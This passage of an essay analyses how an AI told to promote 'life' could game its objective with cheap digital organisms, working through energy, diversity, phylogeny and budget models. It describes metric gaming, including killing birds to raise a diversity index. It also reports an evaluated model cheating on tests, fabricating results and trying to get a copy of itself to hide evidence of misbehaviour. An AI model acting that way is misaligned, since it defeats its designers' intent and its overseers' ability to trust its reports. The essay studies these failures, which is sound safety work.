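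Refuting strong artificial life would therefore show that the designers had chosen a poor definition, but it wouldn't change the AI's score. Adding "simulations don't count" to the definition might not change the score either. That rule would exclude a computer model of a whale, but if Pennock is right, Avida's programs are not simulations of evolution.

The debate matters more if the designers tell the AI to promote "life" without defining the word. The AI would then have to weigh Langton's arguments against Boden's, and might well remain unsure. That uncertainty wouldn't necessarily protect living things. If the AI measured success by the number of organisms and thought there was a 10% chance that Avida's programs were alive, a million programs would earn as much expected credit as 100,000 deer.

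## On which measures of life are simulations cheap?

Digital organisms are an inefficient way for an AI to earn credit if each copy counts and bacteria count too. On present computers, the programs in Tierra and Avida use far more energy per copy than the bacterium *E. coli* does. But software needs far fewer resources than any large organism. It can also raise some other measures, such as diversity or the number of generations, using almost no resources, though it can't raise biomass at all.

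### The energy needed for one copy

The fastest published runs use wafer-scale chips, which are single processors about the size of a dinner plate. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Verify*, describe a run on a chip with more than 880,000 cores. It held 226.1 million agents and completed about 8,750 generations per second:

226.1 × 10⁶ × 8,750 ≈ 2.0 × 10¹² copies per second

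*A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) reports that a server with this kind of chip uses 23 kW, or 23,000 joules per second. Each copy therefore takes about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ joules, or 12 nanojoules (nJ).

However, these agents are not digital organisms. Moreno and colleagues call them a "dummy agent model" for testing ways to track ancestry. *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* (Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar run that made 954 trillion copies in 24 minutes. Each genome was a single number for fitness, plus markers that recorded its ancestry. The software chose and copied the parents, as happens with Hintze's bus schedules.

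Programs that copy themselves need much more energy. Tierra's ancestor executes 813 instructions for each copy after its first. Suppose a processor core needs 100 of its own instructions to interpret each one, and runs 3 billion per second on 10 watts. A copy then takes 81,300 / (3 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ seconds and uses 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ joules. Because the three processor figures are assumed, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

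In *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale*, Moreno, Yang and colleagues (2024) put Avida's speed at about 200 million copies a day on a single processor. At the same assumed 10 watts, the processor uses 864,000 joules a day, or about 0.0043 joules per copy.

Biologists disagree about how much energy a bacterium needs. Ortega-Arzola, Higgins and Cockell (2024), in *The minimum energy required to build a cell*, calculated a thermodynamic minimum of 0.095 nanojoules (nJ) for assembling an *E. coli* cell from its building blocks. Real cells use more. In *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, Martin (2026) estimates from measured growth that a cell's supply of ATP, the molecule that carries its energy, is about 10.5 billion molecules per division. He argues that the biologist Michael Lynch's energy estimates would require 44 billion, which he considers impossible. At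 35,000 joules per mole of ATP, the conversion that Ortega-Arzola and colleagues use, Martin's figure is 0.61 nJ and the higher one is 2.6 nJ. By either figure, the bacterium uses less energy than a simulated organism.

The margin is smaller if we count all the energy in the bacterium's food. *E. coli* gets roughly 30 ATP from each glucose molecule, so it burns about 350 million glucose molecules per division, which contain 1.7 nJ. It also uses glucose as building material. A cell has about 0.28 picograms of dry matter, roughly half of it carbon, and the glucose that supplies this carbon contains another 5.6 nJ, for a total of about 7 nJ.

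| What makes or receives the copy | Energy per copy (nJ) | Multiple of *E. coli*'s ATP use |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, ATP only | 0.61 | 1 |
| *E. coli*, all the glucose it takes in | 7 | 12 |
| Agent on a wafer-scale chip, copied by the software | 12 | 19 |
| Tierra's ancestor on one core (rough estimate) | 270,000 | 440,000 |
| Avida program on one processor (10 W assumed) | 4,300,000 | 7,000,000 |

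An AI could use much less energy per copy than the last two rows show by writing a small self-copying program for a wafer-scale chip. If each copy took 100 times as long as a copy in the 2026 run, it would use about 1,200 nJ. That is only a guess, but at that figure the bacterium would still use far less energy per copy.

The comparison also depends on whether we count the energy in sunlight or in the sugar and electricity made from it. Crops store roughly 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, while solar panels convert roughly 20%. A bacterium fed on crop sugar therefore needs about 700 nJ of sunlight, and an agent on the wafer needs about 60 nJ. A field of solar panels could produce more of these simple agents than a sugar beet field of the same size could produce bacteria. It would still produce far fewer copies of Tierra's ancestor than the beet field would produce bacteria, because each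 copy needs over a million nanojoules of sunlight.

The chip costs more than the electricity to run it. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* estimates a price of $2 million to $3 million per server. Over five years, a $2.5 million server would use about $100,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and make about 120 trillion copies per dollar spent. A dollar buys about a kilogram of glucose, which could feed roughly 2,000 trillion new bacteria. The bacteria would also need tanks and other nutrients, so the real difference is smaller.

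Biology's advantage may not last. *Disruptive Changes in Field Equation Modeling* (2022) reports that an earlier wafer-scale chip used 24.6 kW on average in a physics calculation. If the 2024 wafer run drew the same power, each copy took about 77 nJ, over six times as much as in the 2026 run. Part of the improvement came from putting 256 agents on each core instead of 32. Much larger improvements are physically possible. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so overwriting memory with the ancestor's 400 bits could in principle take about a billionth of a nanojoule.

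### If every data centre ran digital organisms

The International Energy Agency puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025. This is about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules. At the energy costs above, it would pay for these numbers of copies in a year:

- 1.5 × 10²⁶ simple agents on wafer-scale chips
- 6 × 10²¹ copies of Tierra's ancestor
- 4 × 10²⁰ Avida programs

For the biological side, Martin cites an estimate that about 10⁴⁰ prokaryotic cells, meaning bacteria and similar cells without a nucleus, have ever existed. Spread evenly over four billion years, that is

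10⁴⁰ / (4 × 10⁹) = 2.5 × 10³⁰ cells per year

This historical average is only a rough guide to the present, but it is consistent with the estimate of 5 × 10³⁰ living cells that Moreno and colleagues cite in *Trust, but Verify*. Together, the two figures imply that cells last two years on average, which is plausible because many microbes underground divide very slowly.

Nature therefore makes about 17,000 times as many cells in a year as all data centres could make wafer agents, and about 400 million times as many as they could make copies of Tierra's ancestor. Making as many wafer agents as nature makes cells would take about 8 million TWh a year, roughly 270 times the world's present electricity use.

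### Number of organisms

An AI that got equal credit for every organism would do best by growing bacteria, as the commenter on LessWrong guessed. It might prefer even simpler cells. Ortega-Arzola and colleagues put the minimum energy for JCVI-syn3A, a synthetic cell with a pared-down genome, at 3.7 × 10⁻¹² joules, about a twenty-sixth of the figure for *E. coli*. The AI would use software instead only if it had computers it couldn't put to better use, or if bacteria didn't count.

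Designers may well leave bacteria out for this reason. But if they exclude microbes by name and forget to exclude programs, software becomes the qualifying option that needs the least energy. A deer eats very roughly 10 million joules of food a day. The same energy would run about 37 billion copies of Tierra's ancestor, even on an ordinary processor core.

The result also depends on whether the measure counts births or organisms that currently exist. An AI needs memory more than energy to maintain a large population. The ancestor fits into 50 bytes. Earth has about 3 trillion trees, according to a widely cited estimate, and that many copies of the ancestor would take up 150 terabytes, which fits on eight 20-terabyte disks. This works only if the membership test accepts stored programs. If the programs have to run, the AI also needs working memory and processors, which cost more, but running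 3 trillion programs in turns would still be far cheaper than that many trees.

### Biomass

A digital organism has no biomass in the ordinary sense, so the wafer could run for a century without adding to Mautner's total of kilogram-years. An AI could try to count the hardware as the organism's body, like Olson's organism made of metal and silicon, but then it would get credit for a computer's weight even if the computer ran nothing interesting.

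Measuring life by biomass instead of cell count also removes most of an AI's reason to prefer tiny organisms. Ortega-Arzola and colleagues found that the minimum energy for building a gram of cells varied only from 311 joules for yeast to 354 for an average mammalian cell, with *E. coli* and the synthetic cell in between. Building one mammalian cell, however, takes about 3,900 times as much energy as building one *E. coli* cell.

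Simulated organisms wouldn't count toward an objective that measured life by biomass, but an AI could still satisfy that objective while doing little to protect a meadow. Microbes grow faster than mammals and need less space, so the AI might fill the land with tanks of them.

### Diversity

Ecologists often measure diversity with Hill numbers, which estimate how many equally common species would be as diverse as the actual community. One of them is

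D = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the share of individuals that belong to species i. Four equally common species give exactly 4. If one species makes up 80% of the individuals and two others 10% each, D is about 1.9, because most of the individuals are the same.

Suppose a wood contains 100 birds, 20 from each of five species, so D = 5. An AI now runs 1,900 programs, each of a different kind. Each bird species makes up 1% of the combined community and each program 0.05%:

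D = exp( 5 × 0.01 × ln 100 + 1,900 × 0.0005 × ln 2,000 ) ≈ 1,720

The score has gone up more than 300-fold, using almost no electricity. If all the birds then died, it would rise again, to 1,900. There are 20 birds of each species but only one of each program, so the birds make the community less even. An AI maximising the score would have a reason to get rid of the birds even if keeping them took no resources.

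The programs would hardly need to differ. Adding ten unused instructions to Tierra's ancestor allows 32¹⁰ (about 10¹⁵) versions, all of which could behave the same way. A stricter definition of a species would make this harder, but biologists' usual test, whether organisms can interbreed, doesn't apply to programs that reproduce alone. Weighting species by biomass instead of number of individuals would give the programs no weight.

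### Kent on copies and near-copies

The physicist Adrian Kent discusses the same problem for human lives in *Replication Ethics* (2019). He warns that an AI told to maximise the number of emulated lives might "find the most easily emulated human life and run it everywhere". An emulated life here is the life of a scanned brain running as software. Kent assumes, for the sake of argument, that such an emulation is conscious and as valuable as an ordinary person.

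In his thought experiment, Alice and many other people are dying, but someone can still scan their brains. We can run N different people in isolated simulations, or run exactly the same life of Alice N times. Running Alice N times costs less, because we need only one scan and have to do any work on making the software more efficient only once. If each life has value V and these values add up, both options are worth NV, so we should choose Alice.

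Kent describes two intuitions against this. The first, replication futility, is that running Alice's life again adds nothing. The second, replication inferiority, is that N copies of Alice are worth less than N different people, though a repeat may still add something. He finds it hard to escape the intuition that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people. He doesn't think the usual argument about diminishing returns explains this, since nobody in his example can tire of Alices as they might of oranges.

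A rule against exact copies would not be enough. The AI could change the shade of one pixel in each Alice's field of vision and call the results different lives. Kent argues that changes this small can't matter much, so if identical copies add little or no value, near-copies must also add little. An AI would then need a distance d(L, L′) between any two lives, and a rule for how the value of a group depends on the distances within it. He suggests a continuity condition:

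d(L, L′) < ε implies |V(L) − V(L′)| < δ(ε), where δ(0) = 0

Under this condition, very similar lives must have very similar values. This alone doesn't stop the AI from running Alice everywhere, because two identical lives could each be worth V and together be worth 2V. Preventing this requires a rule for valuing groups of lives, which Kent doesn't provide.

There is a rule of this kind for ecological communities. In 2012 the mathematicians Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a version of the Hill number that takes similarity into account:

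D = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln sᵢ )

Here sᵢ is the average similarity between species i and the whole community, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). If the bird species in the wood have nothing in common with each other or with the programs, and any two programs are 99% similar, D is about 1.3. The birds alone scored 5, so running the programs now lowers the score.

The AI would then look for programs that the similarity rule counts as different. If the rule compared code, programs that behave identically could be made to count as different by filling their unused parts with random instructions. A rule that compared behaviour would be harder to exploit, but someone would have to decide which behaviour matters. Running the same system again might not help the AI much, because the pattern of common and rare instructions that Dorn found in Avida recurs. Dorn, Nealson and Adami (2011), in *Monomer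 Abundance Distribution Patterns as a Universal Biosignature*, looked for it in 350 populations with two very different ancestors and seven mutation rates.

Discounting similar lives also risks undervaluing biological life. Kent asks whether one worker ant's life is much different from another's, and asks the same about cows, flatworms and amoebas. He also shows that if the space of possible lives is limited in a certain mathematical sense, any large enough population must contain near-copies. He strongly cautions against applying the idea to existing people, because people could use it to dehumanise groups they dislike. With a steep discount, an AI that values life might give a herd of 200 deer hardly more credit than a herd of ten.

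### Evolutionary history

Conservation biologists sometimes value species by how much evolutionary history they represent. They draw a family tree and add up the lengths of its branches. Two species that split 10 million years ago have 20 million years of branches between them. A species with no close relatives adds a long branch, so losing it lowers the total a lot.

Software can raise this total with very little computing if the branches are measured in generations. Moreno and colleagues (2024) report that Avida completes about 20,000 generations a day on one processor. *E. coli* in a flask of Lenski's long-term evolution experiment goes through about six. The flask's effective population is about 30 million, against 10,000 for Avida, so both make roughly 200 million copies a day. They would therefore score about the same if copies were counted, but Avida would score over 3,000 times higher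 if generations along a lineage were counted.

The wafer is even faster, completing 5 million generations in about ten minutes in the 2026 run. Bacteria kept growing continuously can go through about 72 generations a day, so they would need 190 years to reach that number. Humans, at 25 years per generation, would need 125 million years.

If branches are measured in years, an AI could still build up a large total by simulating many short lineages. The tuatara, a reptile from New Zealand, split from its closest living relatives roughly 250 million years ago. Running 250 million separate lineages for one year adds the same total length, and a single wafer already holds 226 million agents. The AI would have to keep the lineages apart, and each might need its own population to count as evolving, so this would take more computation than simulating 250 million agents. A measure that rewarded the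 age of each lineage, instead of the sum, would be much harder to game, because no program that starts running today can have a 250-million-year history by next year.

An AI that got credit for total branch length might also prevent its digital organisms from adapting. Moreno and colleagues compared wafer runs in which only harmful mutations occurred with runs that also allowed beneficial ones. The trees from the first group consistently had a greater total branch length. With beneficial mutations, the descendants of a successful agent can replace all the others, which removes long branches from the tree.

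Documenting the history wouldn't be much of an obstacle either. Singhvi and colleagues reconstructed the family trees of a billion sampled agents from their ancestry markers in under three hours.

### Complexity

Complexity has no agreed measure, and simple measures are easy to inflate. Length is the easiest, since anyone can add filler to a program. Repetitive filler adds little to the length of a genome's shortest description, but random filler adds a lot because it has no short description. Noise would therefore score higher on this second measure than a working program of the same length.

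Adami has proposed a more demanding measure, the amount of information that a genome holds about its environment. Filler doesn't count, because changing it doesn't affect the organism's fitness. Tierra's ancestor holds at most 400 bits, the size of its whole genome. The default ancestor that Dorn and colleagues used in Avida has 20 instructions from a library of 29, so it holds at most 97 bits. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million base pairs, each worth at most two bits, so its limit is about 9.2 million bits.

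An AI could close this gap by changing the environment instead of the organism. Suppose it created a world that rewarded programs for matching a list of 10 million random bits (just 1.25 megabytes). Programs could gradually evolve to store the whole list, and each would then hold more information about its environment than *E. coli* possibly could. Such an organism would be uninteresting, because it would only have memorised a list. The measure works reasonably well for biologists because they can't design the environment to raise the score.

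Measures based on what organisms can do would be harder to satisfy. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues followed, one logic operation took over a hundred mutational steps to evolve, and that operation is far simpler than what a bacterium does to stay alive. But the score would still depend on a list of functions, and an AI that could predict the list would have no reason to evolve anything else.

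If the measure adds up information over all organisms, biology far exceeds simulations. Moreno and colleagues cite estimates that the biosphere contains 5.3 × 10³⁷ DNA base pairs and has the storage and processing capacity of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ supercomputers from around 2015. But most of those base pairs are copies of the same genes, so discounting repetition would narrow the gap.

### Open-ended evolution

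Rewarding open-ended evolution may leave many of these problems unsolved, even though it seems to stop an AI from repeatedly earning credit for the same small program. Researchers have proposed various requirements for open-ended evolution, such as a continuing supply of new forms or growing complexity. In *Open-Endedness for the Sake of Open-Endedness* (2019), Hintze presented a simple evolving program that he said met all the proposed requirements. He concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly instead of pursuing open-endedness for its own sake.

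Tim Taylor, another artificial-life researcher, replied in 2020. He agreed that the field needs precise definitions of complexity and diversity, but argued that open-endedness is worth studying in its own right. His framework distinguishes evolution that explores a fixed space of possibilities from evolution that expands the space or opens up new kinds of possibility, and he used it to explain the limitations of Hintze's program. For an AI objective, both men could be right, because a better definition would exclude Hintze's program, but a designer who had used the published requirements before 2019 would have given it full credit.

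Sayama, who made the evolving loops described earlier, has also worked on achieving open-endedness with less computation. In his Hash Chemistry, collections of particles compete, and their fitness is set by a hash function, which turns any input into a practically arbitrary number. The function can score a collection of any size, so larger forms can always evolve. The original version simulated the particles in space, which required a lot of computation. In 2024 Sayama published *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System*, which describes a version without space that needs far less computation. In this version, the average and maximum sizes of the replicating collections grew much more than in the original, with no apparent limit.

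An AI that got credit for unbounded growth in size could simply run this model. It is less clear that it would get credit for open-ended evolution in a richer sense, since larger collections with arbitrary fitness values don't have to do anything new. Nobody has shown a system that needs little computing power and keeps producing new kinds of organisms as life on Earth has done. Moreno and colleagues cite evidence that limited computing power has held back such experiments, so an AI with a large data centre might get further than researchers have.

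A simulation would also have an advantage if the measure covered only a few years. The trees in a forest will hardly evolve in a decade, even though the forest may be part of the most open-ended process we know of. A simulation on a wafer can run through more generations in an afternoon than the trees' ancestors did in tens of millions of years.

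## Why might an agent choose simulations and neglect living things?

An AI can value living things and still spend nothing on them. This happens if its objective simply adds up the credit from living things and from programs, and programs add more credit per dollar. If each extra program adds less credit than the one before, the AI will usually spend something on both.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose an AI has $100 million for promoting life. It spends c million on conserving biological life and s million on running digital organisms, so c + s = 100. Conservation earns 1 point per million dollars and simulations earn 3. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) The score is a weighted sum:

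score = c + 3s

Conservation alone earns 100 points, an even split earns 200 and simulations alone earn 300. Each million that the AI moves from conservation to simulations adds two points, so it moves everything. Even if simulations earned only 1.01 points per million, the AI would abandon conservation to gain a single point.

If the measure is biomass, which programs can't raise, the AI would instead spend the whole budget on living things.

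Now suppose that returns diminish, so that each extra million earns less than the one before. Square roots have this property:

score = 10√c + 30√s

Conservation alone still earns 100 points and simulations alone still earn 300, but a mixture now earns more than either. Moving the first $1 million from simulations to conservation adds 10 points and loses only about 1.5. The best split is $10 million for conservation and $90 million for simulations, which earns about 316.

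A shared budget may not protect conservation much, however. If the score uses square roots, a threefold advantage for simulations means they get nine times as much money, and a thousandfold advantage would leave conservation with about $100 of the $100 million. Logarithms would protect it better. If the score were ln(number of living things) + ln(number of programs), and both numbers grew in proportion to spending, the AI would spend half on each no matter how cheap programs became. Making programs a thousand times cheaper would only add a constant, ln 1,000, to the score.

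The returns also have to diminish separately for living things and for programs. If the objective took the square root of the combined total, the AI would still put all its resources into simulations, because whatever maximises a total also maximises its square root.

Even with a plain weighted sum, the AI might fund some conservation, because some projects earn many more points per dollar than others. Suppose the AI has $100 million, and protecting a reef earns 8 points per million, clearing rats from an island earns 4 and restoring a marsh earns 2. Each project costs $10 million. If simulations earn 3 points per million, the AI funds the reef and the island and spends the remaining $80 million on computers. If better chips raise simulations to 5 points, it funds only the reef and the computers. Neglect could therefore increase gradually as hardware improves, without any change in the objective.

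### A measure that works until an AI pushes it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls one kind of AI failure perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post about his book *Superintelligence*, describes it as a request that turns out to be "most satisfiable in unforeseen and destructive ways". An AI that runs Avida when its designers wanted forests would be an example.

Another of his categories is infrastructure profusion, which the forum wiki entry *Malignant AI failure mode* describes as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts an older example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. The computers would be only a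 means to the proof.

A life-valuing AI could fail in both ways at once. Counting programs as life would be the perverse instantiation, and the infrastructure needed to run them, such as data centres and solar farms, could cover land. Excluding programs would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second, since an AI that counted only cells as life might cover the same land with tanks of microbes.

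Both failures are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a reasonable measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of judging scientists by how many papers they publish, which is likely to produce more papers of lower average quality.

Extremal Goodhart is the version of this problem that fits simulations best. A proxy tracks its target in ordinary cases but stops tracking it when an agent pushes the proxy to values far outside them. For example, a survey of river valleys might find 400 kinds of self-replicating things in the healthiest valley and 150 in the most polluted. Someone who used this number to choose between restoration plans would probably choose well. A server holding a billion variants of Tierra's ancestor would score 2.5 million times higher than the best valley. But the survey included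 no servers, so its results are no evidence that a place with such a score is healthy.

The harm a flawed objective does depends on how widely the AI searches for plans. An AI that could only rank ten plans written by ecologists might do good work with the same objective, because none of those plans would involve simulated life.

### Neglect needs only a budget

An AI needs little power to neglect living things, only a budget or someone who follows its advice about how to spend one. If a foundation asked an AI to spend its conservation money, the AI could run simulations instead of restoring a river, using only the money it was given.

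The harm is limited to the loss of whatever the money would have achieved. People could also notice the missing work, stop using the AI and fund the river themselves. Neglect is much more serious if many organisations use the same system, or if people stop looking after living things because they assume the AI is doing it.

### What displacement requires

Taking land, energy or materials from living things requires more power than neglecting them, but an AI might not need force to do it. An AI with money could buy a marsh and build on it legally, or buy so much electricity that power companies dam another river.

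How much the simulations would harm living things depends on their scale. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite an estimate that each square metre of land gets on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day. If solar panels convert 20% of it, today's data centres would need about 2,400 square kilometres of panels, slightly less than the area of Luxembourg. Building those panels could ruin particular habitats but not the biosphere. Making as many simple wafer agents as nature makes cells would need roughly 40 million square kilometres of panels, more than a quarter of the world's land.

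No company or government could do the second of these today. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains that Bostrom's worst cases also assume an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage" over every other intelligence. Even a minor error in such an AI's goals could be disastrous.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy model to show why a powerful agent might displace things it values. Their "Bit Universe" has several regions, each with a row of places that hold a 1, a 0 or an X. The agent can burn a 1 or a 0, which turns it permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. The agent's score is the number of 1s, with a different weight for each region.

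If a region has a weight of zero, the agent burns all or all but one of the places in it, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to improve. The agent may also burn places in a region with a positive weight. Suppose a 1 in region A is worth 2 points and a 1 in region B is worth 5. If B has a 0, the agent will burn the 1 in A and use the energy to change the 0 in B to a 1, for a gain of 3 points. But if there is a spare 0 in some other region, it may burn that instead and leave the 1 in A alone.

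The 1 in region A could stand for a marsh, region B for a data centre and the spare 0 for bare desert. We can then infer from the model that an AI that gives marshes some credit would build in the desert first. Once the desert ran out, it would build on the marsh if programs there earned more credit than the marsh did. An AI might also clear a wood whose resources it didn't need, because the death of the birds in the wood raised the score on the diversity index that ignores similarity.

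Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the agent in their model is unrealistically capable, because it always finds the best possible plan. They say the model isn't suited to working out when a limited agent would start behaving this way.

They also cite an estimate that the plants and other biomass on an average square metre of land contain about 100 million joules of chemical energy. Sunlight delivers that much energy to the same area in only about ten days, so an AI that wanted energy would have more reason to want the land under a forest than the wood.

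### How cheaply could an AI spare living things?

Nate Soares argues in the LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to living things would have no reason to spare them just because more energy is available elsewhere, since it could use both the Sun and the biosphere. He compares living things to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The remaining horses survive mostly because some people like them.

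The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that an AI would give up very little by sparing humans. He guessed that a powerful AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing them, and that keeping the Earth livable might delay its plans by about a month. If so, even a tiny preference for keeping humans alive would be enough to save them. He worried more about conflicts in which AIs grab resources to beat a rival, and about pollution from rapid industrialisation.

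The budget model suggests that a life-valuing AI might neglect living things even though it is designed to prefer them, so Christiano's reply may be less encouraging than it seems. Suppose an AI could preserve the biosphere with a trillionth of its resources. If its score is a weighted sum, it will do so only if the biosphere earns more credit than the programs it could run with that trillionth. With square roots, it would set aside a millionth of its resources for living things even if simulations had a thousandfold advantage, which is far more than the biosphere needs. Protection would start to fail only when the advantage reached about a million.

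Soares agreed that an AI might well care a little about something like humans, but he thought it might then build an "optimized" facsimile of them. A life-valuing AI that replaced a forest with digital organisms would be doing something similar, although a self-copying program resembles a forest much less than a facsimile would resemble a human.

### Speed, control and easy counting

An AI could prefer simulations even when they earn somewhat fewer points, because they produce results sooner and more reliably. Suppose restoring a river would earn 100 points in ten years and has a 60% chance of working. An AI that discounts future points by 5% a year would value the project at about 37 points now, so it would prefer a simulation that was almost certain to earn 40 points tomorrow.

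Ray described similar advantages for scientists. He told the University of Delaware's Messenger that evolution in Tierra was fast enough to study on a large scale while "keeping track of the genetic code of individuals", and that he could repeat a run exactly to find anything he had missed. Nobody can repeat the recovery of a fish population in this way. An AI can also restart a simulated population from a saved copy if it dies out.

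Programs are also much easier to count than living things. The host system records every birth and death, whereas ecologists have to estimate the number of deer in a forest from samples. This would matter most if people rewarded the AI only for life that they could verify.

### Ray's two reserves

In a March 1995 technical report, *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray proposed spreading Tierra across thousands of computers and letting its programs evolve freely. He hoped for a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the period over 500 million years ago when complex animals appeared and diversified rapidly. According to the California Academy of Sciences, he had estimated that a single machine able to support enough complexity would cost $300 million, so he asked people for spare computer time instead.

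Tierra was to run as a low-priority process, using only processor time that a computer's owner didn't need. Ray expected the programs to evolve ways of finding idle machines, perhaps by migrating around the planet each day to stay where it was night and people were asleep. He compared the useful programs that might evolve to rice, silk moths and penicillin mould, which nobody would have thought of inventing.

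Ray, who had spent 20 years studying tropical forests, called carbon chemistry "a lousy medium for information processing", but he still wanted to protect forests. *A Proposal to Create Two Biodiversity Reserves*, a page on his website, presents a plan for a digital reserve where new forms of life could evolve, alongside a plan to secure the future of existing ones by protecting some of the last large areas of rainforest in the Sarapiquí region of Costa Rica.

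The two projects hardly competed, because donors would pay for the forest while volunteers would give the digital reserve processor time that would otherwise have gone unused. In the budget model, each project had its own budget, so more digital organisms didn't mean fewer trees. An AI that could spend the same money on either would have to choose between them.

Network Tierra had other safeguards. The *Network Tierra FAQ* compares the software to a screen saver and explains that digital organisms could reach only machines whose owners had installed it. Owners could also stop it whenever they liked, and Ray worried that without some reward they would do so within days or weeks. An AI that got credit for each organism would have a reason to remove all these limits, for example by giving Tierra priority over the owner's work.

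The reserve ran on a smaller scale than Ray had hoped. In early runs, programs that began with two cell types lost the one that gathered information about other machines. Blakeslee, in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, reported a later run on 150 computers around the world. It began after a programmer had fixed bugs in the sensory system, and the programs kept both cell types. In *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray later reported a rise from two cell types to three, and wrote that there was no evidence yet whether digital evolution could come anywhere near the potential of organic evolution.

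The early losses are partly due to selection for fast copying. Ray explained in his 1995 report that on a single machine, a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copies itself quickly will beat a much more complex one, which takes longer to copy. He hoped that a large and varied network would favour more complex behaviour instead.

### Would an AI trained on human language know better?

A serious objection to this scenario is that an AI trained on human writing would surely know that conservationists don't mean self-copying programs when they talk about life. Heylighen makes a general version of this objection, arguing that language models absorb human values along with knowledge because they learn from text that expresses both. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis for these models, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He also argues that their goals come from users'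 prompts and that they have no drive of their own to dominate or compete for resources.

The usual reply is that an agent can understand a goal without being driven by it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the objective that people use to train a system from the one that the system uses when it plans. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that the two objectives only have to agree on the training data, and gives humans as an example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but people act out of pleasure, love and curiosity, and even a biologist who understands this can still use contraception.

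The strength of this reply depends on how the AI gets its goal. It is strongest if engineers write the score as a formula and use a language model only to predict what each plan would do. The model might encode exactly what the engineers meant by "life", but the formula would not use that information.

This argument is weaker if someone just asks a language model to promote life. The model then has to interpret the request, probably relying mainly on its knowledge of what people mean. The reply shows that such a model could still go wrong, but not that it is likely to. The danger would be greater if the prompt included a Darwinian definition of life and an instruction to follow it exactly.

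An AI trained with rewards for promoting life could learn to value either being made of cells or being able to copy itself, if everything that earned a reward during training had both properties.

Heylighen also argues that no computer could work out the value of every possible outcome, because the real world has too many interacting variables. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could find the best of all possible plans, as the agent in the Bit Universe does. But a life-valuing AI could neglect a river after finding just one plan that scores higher than restoring it, and a plan to run simulations is easy to score because the programs on a server are very easy to count. Heylighen accepts that AI systems trained by reward do exploit loopholes in badly specified rewards.

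### Evidence from current AI systems

Recent models sometimes take options that their instructions rule out. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating on software tasks than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

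METR was trying to estimate how long a task Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The answer depended heavily on what counted as success:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated length of task |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and the 95% interval for the last one runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. Still, the same behaviour earned a score over 20 times higher when cheating counted. A life-valuing AI's score could jump in a similar way if programs passed its test for what counts as alive.

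Misunderstanding the tasks is unlikely to explain all of this. METR observed that Sol reasoned about how the evaluation worked, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. In documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." This supports the reply that understanding a goal isn't enough. But METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, and passing software tests is a very different task from deciding what to do with a wetland.

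*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), a set of biologically themed tests, is closer to the budget model. It tests for behaviour like that of a runaway optimiser, an agent that pursues one goal at the expense of everything else. Some tasks require a model to keep a quantity within a healthy range (homeostasis), as the body does with its temperature. In others, the model has to look after several quantities at once or balance goals that have no upper limit. In a post about the project, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta asked whether runaway optimisation is still a problem for language models, and concluded that it clearly is.

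If language models tend to collapse several goals into one, an AI might pursue whichever was easier to increase, living things or programs, even if its designers gave it separate, diminishing credit for each. This inference is tentative because the test environments are very simple and none offers a choice between living things and simulations.

Sometimes an agent neglects living things because it plans poorly. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) had groups of language-model agents share a simulated fishery for 12 months. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and all the Llama models typically took over 70% of the fish in the first harvest, and the stock collapsed within a month or two. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took less than half and kept the fishery going for the full year. Destroying a stock they needed for later harvests didn't help the weaker models, so their failure looks more like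 incompetence than specification gaming. A more capable AI would be less likely to make that mistake, but it would be better at finding ways to raise its score with simulations.

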